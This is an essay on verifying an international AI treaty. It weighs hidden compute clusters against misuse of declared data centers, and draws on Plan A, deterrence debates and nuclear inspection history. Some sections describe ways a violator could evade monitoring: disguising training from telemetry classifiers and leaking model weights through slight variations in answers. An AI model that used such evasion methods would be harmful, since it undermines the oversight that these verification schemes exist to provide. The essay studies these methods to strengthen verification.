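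Until inspectors get inside a suspected site, the evidence might be a heat signature, unexplained electrical equipment or the word of a defector. The draft lets a state take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" but doesn't define the term. The state can also act alone, and the council reviews its decision afterward.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that technical experts can't set this standard. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley wants the parties to an AI agreement to decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens next, with milder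 responses available, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. These would be useful when evidence is doubtful, because a government whose only option is an air strike will probably do nothing until it is sure.

By the time a hidden cluster is detected, the violator may have trained and copied the model. Daley writes that detection at that point "provides information, not a warning", and seizing the chips won't get the model back.

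### Plan A and its estimates

The most detailed plan that accepts this risk is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for its earlier scenario "AI 2027". It describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the central proposal as a "verified slowdown" between the two countries.

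The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to sites each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, estimates that they could track 98.5 percent of existing chips. The MIRI draft would halt advances in AI capabilities, whereas under Plan A the two countries would jointly raise a cap on capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as capable as the most brilliant people.

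Plan A relies heavily on denying chips to violators. It calls for publishing the methods used to train frontier models, so a hidden project would get many of its ideas from public sources. Plan A predicts that such a project would still fall behind for lack of chips, which are easier to guard than ideas.

The proposal also covers what happens if the deal collapses. American data centers built after the agreement would go in Mongolia, close to China, and Chinese ones in Canada, close to the United States. Neither country could defend its new hardware there, and each would destroy its own before the other could seize it. This is meant to prevent either country from openly breaking the deal and keeping all the computing power accumulated under it.

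One co-author estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a hidden project overtakes the deal or is on track to, and cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or significantly degrading in its first ten years. The co-author thinks breakdown is the bigger danger because it is more likely and its consequences would be only slightly better than those of a successful hidden project.

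These numbers are judgments, and no one has measured anything like them. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many on the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they remain very uncertain. The 20 percent also combines the chance of an attempt with the chance that it succeeds. If the chance of an attempt were 50 percent, an attempt would have a 40 percent chance of succeeding, which would not be much of a deterrent.

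The two risks also overlap. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. Fear of a hidden cluster could therefore end the treaty even if the cluster didn't exist. Some of the 50 percent is probably due to the problem of hidden projects, and better detection would reduce both figures.

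### Whether either government would try

After Plan A's release, some readers argued that this worry was exaggerated, because if the United States and China were frightened enough to accept such a deal, they would be too frightened to cheat on it. One reader thought that espionage would probably expose a hidden project anyway and that bombing would follow.

Others replied that fear of an accident doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, because a country that secretly builds more powerful AI keeps the strategic advantage for itself but shares the danger with everyone. Suppose going one step past the treaty's limit gives the cheater an advantage worth 10, sets its rival back by 10, and exposes each to an expected harm of 3 from an accident. Together they lose 6, so they have good reason to ban it, but the cheater alone gains 7. If the expected harm to each were 12, the cheater would lose 2 and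 no one would have to deter it.

More fearful governments might agree on a lower limit, and the next step beyond it would again be dangerous enough to ban but still tempting. One reader answered that countries sometimes keep their promises even when doing so disadvantages them. That may be true, but it is a reason other than fear to expect compliance. Fear alone seems more likely to prevent a secret leap to superintelligence than a modest violation for military advantage.

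According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, if both governments had an algorithm so efficient that neither could tell whether the other was using it, each would have to hold back without knowing whether its rival was doing the same. That takes much more conviction than signing an agreement when you can check the other side's compliance.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a US think tank, argues that China is behind in models and hardware, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. That incentive is real, but a country that benefits from the slowdown also loses more if its cheating ends the slowdown.

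Whether a government complies may depend as much on its satisfaction with the treaty's terms as on its fear of superintelligence. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead or who sets the limits. A government that felt the treaty had locked it into second place would have a motive to cheat even if it believed every warning about superintelligence.

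### Whether threats encourage hiding

Threats of force could make displacement worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* because they expect great powers to sabotage any rival's attempt at AI dominance. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference and escalate if necessary to attacks on data centers. They think treaties will fail without the threat of force. But a state that expects attacks on its large, visible data centers has a reason to use less visible facilities. Delaney notes that a threatened country might continue in hardened underground facilities or spread its training over many places, and that its best strategy might be to avoid racing *visibly*.

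Hendrycks and colleagues consider burying a frontier data center impractical. They say a buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that fortification diverts resources from research and shows rivals what the builder intends.

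These arguments are strongest for the largest facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that cooling a giant underground supercomputer is much harder than cooling a smaller one, and a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips would be tiny by comparison. Dispersal also protects against sabotage. *Refining MAIM* notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and argues that attacks on scattered hardware of different types would mostly cause delays.

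A treaty creates another reason to hide chips, because an enemy could use the register of cluster locations to choose targets. A government that feared an attack might keep some chips off the register as insurance, even if it had no plans for forbidden training. Plan A strengthens this incentive by deliberately leaving new data centers exposed. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that one country might destroy both sides' computing for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for example because its own economy relied on it less. Radar can show that a missile is coming, but no equally clear signal shows that an AI project has become dangerous, so it would be hard to tell a justified attack from one made on a pretext. A Plan A author replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the status quo.

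Threats would encourage declaration if governments aimed them at undeclared chips and reliably spared declared ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states can spare data centers that only run consumer services. The MIRI draft allows force only to stop the development of superintelligence, and bans using force for wider military aims. A government that didn't trust those promises would still want a hidden reserve of chips, and inspectors who found it could not easily tell whether it was kept as insurance or to prepare for a breach.

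## The argument that declared data centers remain the cheaper route

A determined violator may not need a hidden cluster, though critics and defenders of monitoring often assume it would end up with one. Declared sites would hold nearly all the AI chips, and their owners would already have paid for the chips, connected them to the grid and hired people to run them. A violator that can use those chips without getting caught has no reason to build a worse data center in secret.

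In the payoff model, a violator did better by misusing a declared site until the chance of detection there passed 25 percent. That figure came from an invented example, but real monitoring would also have to be fairly good before it pushed violators toward hidden clusters. It may not be that good early in a treaty or against some kinds of violation.

### What makes misuse attractive

Monitoring will probably be weakest at the beginning. Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start right away with simple visits to count chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centers. These measures would reveal little about what the chips are computing.

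Counting chips makes it harder to divert them to a hidden cluster, but misusing them in a declared data center stays about as easy as before. Early monitoring could therefore push violators toward declared data centers, the opposite of what critics fear.

This matters most for a state that withheld no chips before the treaty. Some violators will be governments that signed in good faith and changed their minds after an election or a crisis. By then their chips are on the register, and they would have to get hardware past the inspectors to build a hidden cluster. Misusing the registered chips where they are may be their only affordable way to cheat in secret.

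A large declared site can also conceal a small violation. If a verifier can account for 95 percent of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the other 5 percent equals the output of 5,000 chips. Buying that many for a hidden cluster would cost about $156 million at 2025 prices. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, those chips would pass its prohibited threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days. They would need almost eight months to pass a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and more than six years to pass 10²⁷, the highest ceiling in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. Stricter limits therefore make declared sites harder to police, as well as making hidden clusters harder to find.

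Whether a verifier could account for 95 percent is unclear. Doing so requires estimating how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job and how much power it should draw, and Baker and colleagues list this basic step as an open problem. Without those estimates, a verifier has trouble distinguishing an inefficient honest job from an efficient one with something else running beside it. The task also gets harder as countries build more chips. If the declared stock grew a hundredfold, the verifier would have to cut the unexplained share from 5 percent to 0.05 percent to keep the amount of computing a violator could divert from growing.

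A treaty might allow a model in general but ban its use for cyberattacks or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, considers this kind of violation the hardest to detect, because the violator is running an approved model on declared chips and only the purpose is forbidden. Knowing a site's total training computation, or how it divides its time between training and inference, wouldn't help much. A declared site is the obvious place for forbidden work that needs thousands of chips, but work that needs fewer than 16 could be done on a small cluster that the MIRI draft doesn't require anyone to declare.

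Finally, a violator can hope that the verifier will mistake an anomaly for a fault, because large data centers have many faults. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip runs. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day even if nobody were cheating. Inspectors can't treat each one as an incident, but they can watch for an unusual failure rate, which limits how often a violator can use the excuse.

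Violators also have reasons to avoid declared sites, including the people who work there. A commercial data center has many employees who never agreed to join a secret government program. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A hidden cluster lets the violator choose its staff from the start. Among declared sites, a state-run one with a small, carefully vetted workforce is probably the most attractive for misuse.

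A violator could also use declared and hidden computers for the same project, so a verifier shouldn't treat the two as entirely separate problems.

### Open breakout

A government that openly breaks out of the treaty needs no secrecy and can use all its declared computing hardware at once. Monitoring can only give other governments warning, perhaps slightly earlier if inspectors notice preparations.

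The warning is more useful the longer the forbidden work takes. If a country could use a million H100s for one training run at the speed MIRI assumes, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Coordinating that many chips would be difficult, so the real times would be longer, but sanctions usually take much longer than 12 days to have any effect.

Better monitoring of the secret routes makes open breakout more attractive by comparison. That is still an improvement for everyone else, because governments at least know they have to respond to an open violation. But a treaty with excellent detection at declared sites and few hidden chips can still have a serious problem with open breakout.

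Plan A would let the declared stock of chips grow enormously. Chips are easier to guard than algorithms, and having more of them would let developers use safer but less efficient methods. If the deal collapsed, however, both countries could use the chips to race. Plan A calls this stock "dry tinder" and warns that a badly prepared collapse could leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown.

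Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, quantifies the danger. Total computing in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is very uncertain because it extends a rule of thumb across four tenfold increases. A country that broke out of the deal could also immediately start using published algorithms that the deal had banned.

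Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy or disable. It would put data centers within the rival's reach and require each country's chips to receive regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. Forethought doubts this would work quickly enough. If detection took several days, the violator might already have what it wanted, or might have copied the models elsewhere. It could also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance, and could send troops to defend the buildings.

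Forethought's main concern is that the rival might choose not to retaliate. In Plan A's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing and China has 20 percent. If both lose their exposed data centers, they fall back on reserves split roughly as computing was before the deal, with 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. Chinese computing would drop from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. If the United States broke the deal, China would therefore weaken its own position in the race by retaliating. It would also have to destroy chip factories and much of both countries' robot-run industry, or the violator could quickly rebuild. A government might still do all this if it was convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would be catastrophic, but the threat would have to survive changes of leadership and years of lobbying by the companies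 that own the hardware.

Forethought tentatively prefers an alternative in which countries stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. There would be less hardware to seize in a breakout, and countries could always add chips later, which is easier than persuading them to destroy chips they already have. But algorithms leak, and a hidden project could use the leaked ones. Compared with Plan A, this alternative makes a breakout less dangerous but hidden clusters more capable, so the choice between adding chips and improving algorithms partly determines which violation is the greater threat to the treaty.

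### Recognizing training from a chip's sensors

The best experimental evidence on detecting secret misuse comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a verifier could tell that a chip was training a model without seeing the model, the code or the data. Nvidia chips already report nine basic readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. The researchers collected these once a second while running 162 workloads on nine types of chip. They then built a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to distinguish training from other workloads.

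The method relies on the fact that training takes roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. To train on a piece of text, a chip runs the model forward, as in inference, and then does about twice that much computing to work out how to adjust the model. A violator can spread the energy use over time or do less training, but can't train without using that energy.

The researchers also took the violator's role by inventing ways to disguise training as other work, then retrained the classifier to detect them. Over five rounds, they produced 20 families of disguises. Across all workloads, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 percent of the time. How well it detected disguised training depended on how much the violator and the monitor knew about each other.

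| Type of disguised training | Share that the classifier recognized |
|---|---|
| Disguises that were in its training data | 100% |
| New disguises, training spread over several chips | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises, all types, by a violator without a copy of the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| New disguises by a violator that had studied an earlier version | 43–87% |

The multi-chip result is encouraging because serious training uses many chips, and the communication between them gives the classifier more information. Disguising a workload can also increase power use outside the chip. On a desktop computer with a separate power meter, the equipment around the chip used about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but between 180 and 230 watts under several of the disguises. A verifier that compared the chip's readings with a meter at the wall would have had a second chance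 to notice the disguise.

The last row of the table is more worrying, because it shows that a violator that had studied the classifier could evade it up to 94 percent of the time before the researchers retrained it. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a disaster scenario, comparable to infiltrating the agency and stealing its software. Under a treaty, though, the violator might not need to steal the software, since few governments would let a rival install a program in their data centers without examining it first. The verifier could keep its latest version secret and run it on readings it had already collected, but the inspected state would have to agree.

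### False alarms

The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of non-training work, which comes to 306 false alarms in 10,000 honest workloads. The overall error rate of 1.8 percent would give only 180, because it also counts training workloads, and the classifier missed just 1.1 percent of those.

If ten forbidden training runs were mixed in with those 10,000 honest workloads, the classifier would probably flag all ten. But it would raise about 316 alarms in total, and only one in 32 would be real. An accused state could truthfully say that nearly all such alarms are false.

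The error rates apply to 30-second stretches of readings, not to whole jobs. A chip doing honest inference all day produces 2,880 stretches, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 of them. A verifier could ignore isolated flags and act only when a chip's readings resembled training for hours. This would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were random, but an honest job that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it all day.

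Unfamiliar work is likely to cause the most errors. The classifier made no mistakes on undisguised jobs of the kinds it had learned from, but its accuracy fell to 97.6 percent on undisguised jobs of kinds it hadn't encountered. Real data centers do many things that the experiment didn't include, such as serving thousands of users at once. The false-alarm rate at a working site could be higher or lower than 3 percent, and measuring it will require a test at such a site.

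A sensible verifier would use the classifier to choose which jobs to inspect and rely on other evidence to prove a violation. If inspectors reran each of the 306 falsely flagged jobs on a trusted computer, and that check wrongly failed 1 percent of honest jobs, about three would remain for people to investigate. The 1 percent rate is illustrative, and the estimate assumes that the two checks' errors are independent.

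The experiment has other limits. The largest machine had eight chips, all from Nvidia, while a frontier training run uses many thousands. Rahman and Tajdari tried only disguises written in standard AI software, and an expert who programmed the chips at a lower level might write better disguises. They also assumed that nobody could falsify the readings. A state that owns the hardware could try, so the method needs tamper-resistant components that don't yet exist in a form two rivals would trust.

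Even a perfect classifier would show only whether a chip is training a model. Detecting training would not prove a violation if the site's owner has permission to train small models. The classifier also would not help when the violation is a forbidden use of an approved model.

### Network taps

Network taps could reveal more. A tap copies the data passing through a cable, and Cankaya and colleagues propose putting one on every connection between a data center and the outside world. The tap would send the verifier only a hash of each batch of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, while the operator kept the data itself. Later, the verifier would choose hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed facility, where trusted computers would rerun the work.

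Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment. The design therefore uses splitters made of fused glass fiber to give both sides a copy of everything the tap sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The splitters are simple enough to inspect under a microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

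Random sampling can catch large violations even if the verifier checks only a small share of records. If the verifier checks one record in every thousand, a violator with 1,000 false records has a 37 percent chance that the verifier checks none of them. With 5,000 false records, the chance falls below 1 percent. The operator also can't know what software the verifier will later use to analyze old records, so a trick that works today has to work against future programs too, at least for as long as the treaty requires the operator to keep the data.

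So far this is mostly a design. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A single connection at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built a device that performs one of the necessary functions, removing hidden signals from network traffic, at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months for little more than the cost of its salaries, and they want security specialists to attack it.

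The taps that Cankaya and colleagues describe are also meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving the building, not to directly prevent the work, and they succeed only if the results have no other way out. Slight variations in a model's answers could carry hidden data. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips all serving customers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a violator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect this gap to close if AI computations become exactly repeatable, and cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026 as evidence that this is practical at large scale.

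Cankaya's broader plan would combine taps with guards, cameras and checks on the contents of a computer's memory. The goal is for a verifier to be able to install the equipment within months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 percent. Cankaya presents the plan as a draft for others to criticize and says its analysis of possible attacks is underdeveloped. The think tank IFP recommends that government and industry set up test facilities for such technology and build one fully verifiable data center. That would be a useful start, but a treaty would need the equipment at every large site.

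If the United States and China signed a treaty next year, they would probably have good chip counts long before they had good evidence of what the chips were doing. Until then, they could switch off any chips they couldn't monitor properly, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Governments that wanted to keep their AI industries running would have to accept a period when misusing declared chips was easier than hiding a computing cluster.

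### Renting and smuggling

US export controls provide some evidence of how buyers choose between legitimate computers and concealed ones. For several years Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a rule that would have ended this, and renting then became a central way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia hardware, according to TechSpot. The alternative was smuggling, which American prosecutors pursued.

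Large companies seem to have preferred renting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance had apparently used Nvidia chips mainly through remote access. It considers rented computing more than sufficient for training frontier models and for most commercial work. The companies still preferred renting in November 2026, when they expected Washington to tighten the rules. They tried to rent more capacity abroad before that happened, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

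This fits the argument that a violator will use good existing computers if it can. But being able to rent computing cheaply and legally didn't eliminate smuggling, which continued on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing.

This may be partly because buyers have different needs. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that traces illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. An institution doing secret military research may not want its work on a foreign company's computers, however cheap they are. Carnegie also notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require physical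 possession of the chips. The needs of a state planning to break an AI treaty might be closer to those of these buyers than to Alibaba's.

A more basic problem with the comparison to a treaty is that renting was legal, so Chinese companies didn't have to deceive anyone about what they were doing. A violator at a declared site would have to hide forbidden work from inspectors looking for it. The rental market shows that buyers like convenient, legitimate hardware when using it carries no penalty, but not how much monitoring they would tolerate before going elsewhere.

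The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on rented chips will soon provide a better test. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Earlier that month, Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China. If the companies that used to rent turn to smuggled chips, that would be evidence of displacement. If they try to keep renting through firms that conceal who the customer is, that would suggest that misusing legitimate data centers remains cheaper even when it is forbidden. They could instead buy Chinese chips, an option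 that a treaty covering every manufacturer would try to remove.

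## What nuclear inspections show about displacement

Nuclear inspectors have checked declared facilities since the early 1970s, and several governments under inspection have secretly tried to build a bomb since then. Each could take material from an inspected facility or build a secret plant. Their choices are the closest thing to a real test of the argument that monitoring declared sites pushes violators toward hidden ones.

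### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These countries sign comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA, which require them to declare every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and to keep accounts of the material.

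*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. The operator sends the agency an itemized list giving the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and inspectors compare the list with their own measurements. They also check that the books balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350. It should have 450 left. If inspectors find 442, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA assumes a state needs for one bomb. But a 1 percent measurement error on the 800 kilograms the plant handled would also be 8 kilograms, so the largest plants are the hardest to check.

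The IAEA calls the amount of material needed for a bomb a "significant quantity". For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Baker notes that critics consider the IAEA's thresholds too high, and think a state could build a bomb with between an eighth and a half as much. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would notice a loss before the state could finish a weapon.

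A state could try to avoid notice by taking a little from many containers. If it took 100 grams from each of 80 containers in a store of 1,000, it would have its 8 kilograms, and a quick weighing might miss every theft. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample much more precisely. Testing 28 of the 1,000 containers gives them about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one tampered container. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance for the most sensitive material.

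These methods can confirm that a state's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. In *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013) think the system has worked quite well at verifying correctness, but they find its record on completeness troubling.

### The record at declared facilities

Baker found that in about 50 years, no state was known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. In that time, seven NPT members pursued nuclear weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Christensen and colleagues presume that would-be violators considered the risk of discovery at declared facilities too high.

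Baker's evidence is that a wide range of histories and official reports mention no such attempt. They do mention smaller ones by Yugoslavia and South Korea, which reportedly diverted amounts far below what the inspections aim to detect.

Two governments also planned larger diversions. Yugoslavia meant to take material from its civil nuclear industry but canceled its weapons program first. Iraq planned to take uranium from a safeguarded reactor during the crisis after its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and dropped the plan only because coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Inspections did not deter Iraq, probably because a government already facing war had little to fear from being caught. A government in a hurry can be tempted to divert declared material even when inspectors monitor it.

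North Korea is the only state to have joined the NPT without nuclear weapons and acquired them later. Inspectors found early on that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. It eventually announced its withdrawal from the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, which was closer to open breakout than to a secret violation.

### What Iraq and Iran hid

Iraq spent much of the 1980s on a secret program to produce bomb material. Some of the work took place in buildings next to declared facilities. IAEA inspectors visited the site regularly, but their inspections covered only what Iraq had declared, so Iraq didn't need a remote hiding place. The IAEA learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers there.

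Iran kept its enrichment program secret for longer. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) recounts that in 1992, after press reports of undeclared sites, Iran invited inspectors to visit any place they chose, and the inspectors reported that everything they had seen was consistent with peaceful use. In August 2002, an Iranian dissident group revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, though some analysts think American intelligence had already told the IAEA. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2005 that Iran had run a clandestine enrichment program for nearly two decades.

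Iran's safeguards agreement had made this easier. It required Iran to disclose a new facility only six months before bringing in nuclear material, so Iran could legally build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. The IAEA found Iran in breach in June 2003 for failing to report nuclear material and the places where it had stored and processed it, not for building the plant in secret. An AI treaty that let states wait until a data center was almost ready before declaring it would also let violators build most of it in secret.

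Iran later built another secret enrichment plant, Fordow. It told the IAEA about the plant shortly before Western governments revealed it publicly, reportedly because Iran had learned that their intelligence services already knew.

Syria very likely built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed before the IAEA knew of it. Libya also had secret facilities, but eventually disclosed them and gave up its program. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. Routine inspections were not the main source of discovery in any of them. The investigations in Iran, North Korea and Syria began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies, and the one in Iraq began only after a war.

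### The Additional Protocol

The diplomats who designed comprehensive safeguards around 1970 knew that a state might build a secret plant. According to the explanations Baker collected, they expected intelligence agencies to find any such plant and thought few countries could build one. Inspectors also had no good way to search for secret plants, and governments would not have accepted inspectors who could go anywhere. The IAEA had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first, and it rarely asked.

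Iraq discredited these assumptions. The IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as testing surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and negotiated the Additional Protocol to supplement its existing agreements. A state that adopts the protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples at almost any other location in the country, although the state may offer an alternative if it says it can't provide access.

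Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while under a Protocol. But he calls the Protocol nearly untested against such plants. It dates only from the 1990s, and states must choose to adopt it, so a government planning a secret plant can decline to. Iran signed in December 2003, observed the terms for about two years and never ratified. It applied the Protocol again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites. At all three, they found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

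Even with these powers, inspectors find it hard to rule out secret facilities. Of the 132 states with both agreements in force in 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Once the IAEA is satisfied that a state has no secret facilities, it relaxes its checks at the declared ones and accepts a lower chance of detecting diversion. Stolen uranium or spent fuel is much less dangerous in a country with nowhere to process it. An AI verifier could not relax its checks as much, because a diverted chip can work in any building with enough power and cooling.

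### Iran's choice after Natanz

After its exposure, Natanz became a declared plant under inspection. If Iran wanted a bomb, it could misuse Natanz or build another secret plant. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, judged with moderate confidence that Iran "probably would use covert facilities" to make highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

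This is the closest thing in the nuclear record to an official prediction of displacement, but it isn't evidence that displacement occurred. The council uses "moderate confidence" to mean that the information is plausible but not corroborated well enough for a firmer judgment. The published summary doesn't explain why Iran would prefer a covert site.

The same assessment describes Iran moving in the other direction. The council judged with high confidence that Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed its exposure. Iran probably stopped its covert enrichment too, and in January 2006 it resumed enrichment openly. The council inferred that Iran was weighing advantages and disadvantages rather than rushing to build a bomb regardless of the consequences.

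*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* uses "hedging" to mean building up a civilian program while delaying the decision to make a weapon. It predicts that states will hedge when detection is strong and hide when they think they can avoid detection. If that is right, better monitoring can move a state toward legal activity that keeps its options open. A party to an AI treaty could hedge by declaring every chip and accumulating as many as the rules allowed, in case it later decided to break the treaty openly.

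As of late 2026, inspectors no longer know where much of Iran's nuclear material is. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned inspection, and the United States later joined the campaign. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

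Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since, and more nuclear facilities were struck in a second war that began in February 2026. In October, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. In the quarter to mid-November, the IAEA inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, adds that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran rejects unlimited inspections while it faces military threats, and its ambassador argues that holding it responsible for the loss of monitoring blames the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*,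 2026).

Inspectors had verified this uranium stockpile and lost track of it after the attacks, so monitoring did not drive it into hiding, whoever is to blame. Strikes on declared data centers could also cause inspectors to lose track of AI chips. Some chips would probably survive, and the owner would have a reason to move them and an excuse for not saying where they went.

### Does this amount to displacement?

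Inspectors watched declared facilities closely and found no large diversion, while at least four states built secret facilities elsewhere. This pattern fits the displacement argument, but it could have other causes.

Some diversions may have gone unnoticed. Baker doubts that many did, since a state that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, and new leaders often reveal old secrets. A long run of missed diversions is also unlikely if the IAEA meets its target of a 90 percent chance of detecting each attempt. It would miss a single attempt 10 percent of the time, but three in a row only once in a thousand. These odds assume that the attempts don't share something that helps them all escape detection, such as a trick that works every time.

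The weapons programs may also have needed secret plants even if nobody had been inspecting the declared ones. Ordinary reactor fuel can't be made into a bomb without further enrichment, and the plutonium in spent fuel is unusable until someone separates it out. Iraq had no declared enrichment plant to misuse, and neither did Iran before 2003. Inspections could still have influenced whether these countries declared their new plants. The 2007 estimate is better evidence of displacement because Iran had a declared plant by then, and American analysts still expected Iran to use a covert one.

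Fear of attack gives states another reason to hide nuclear facilities. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq's secret enrichment work expanded afterward. A government that feared another attack would want to keep its next facility undeclared, however good the inspections were. We can't tell from the record how much of Iraq's secrecy came from this fear and how much from a wish to avoid inspectors.

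States that inspections deterred completely leave almost no evidence. Only seven of about 185 non-nuclear members of the NPT are on Baker's list. Most of the others probably never wanted a bomb, so inspections explain only part of the low number. But some may have considered one and done nothing because the declared route was too risky and a secret plant too expensive. In the payoff model, both routes have negative payoffs for these states. Counting only the programs that went ahead therefore makes displacement look more common than it was.

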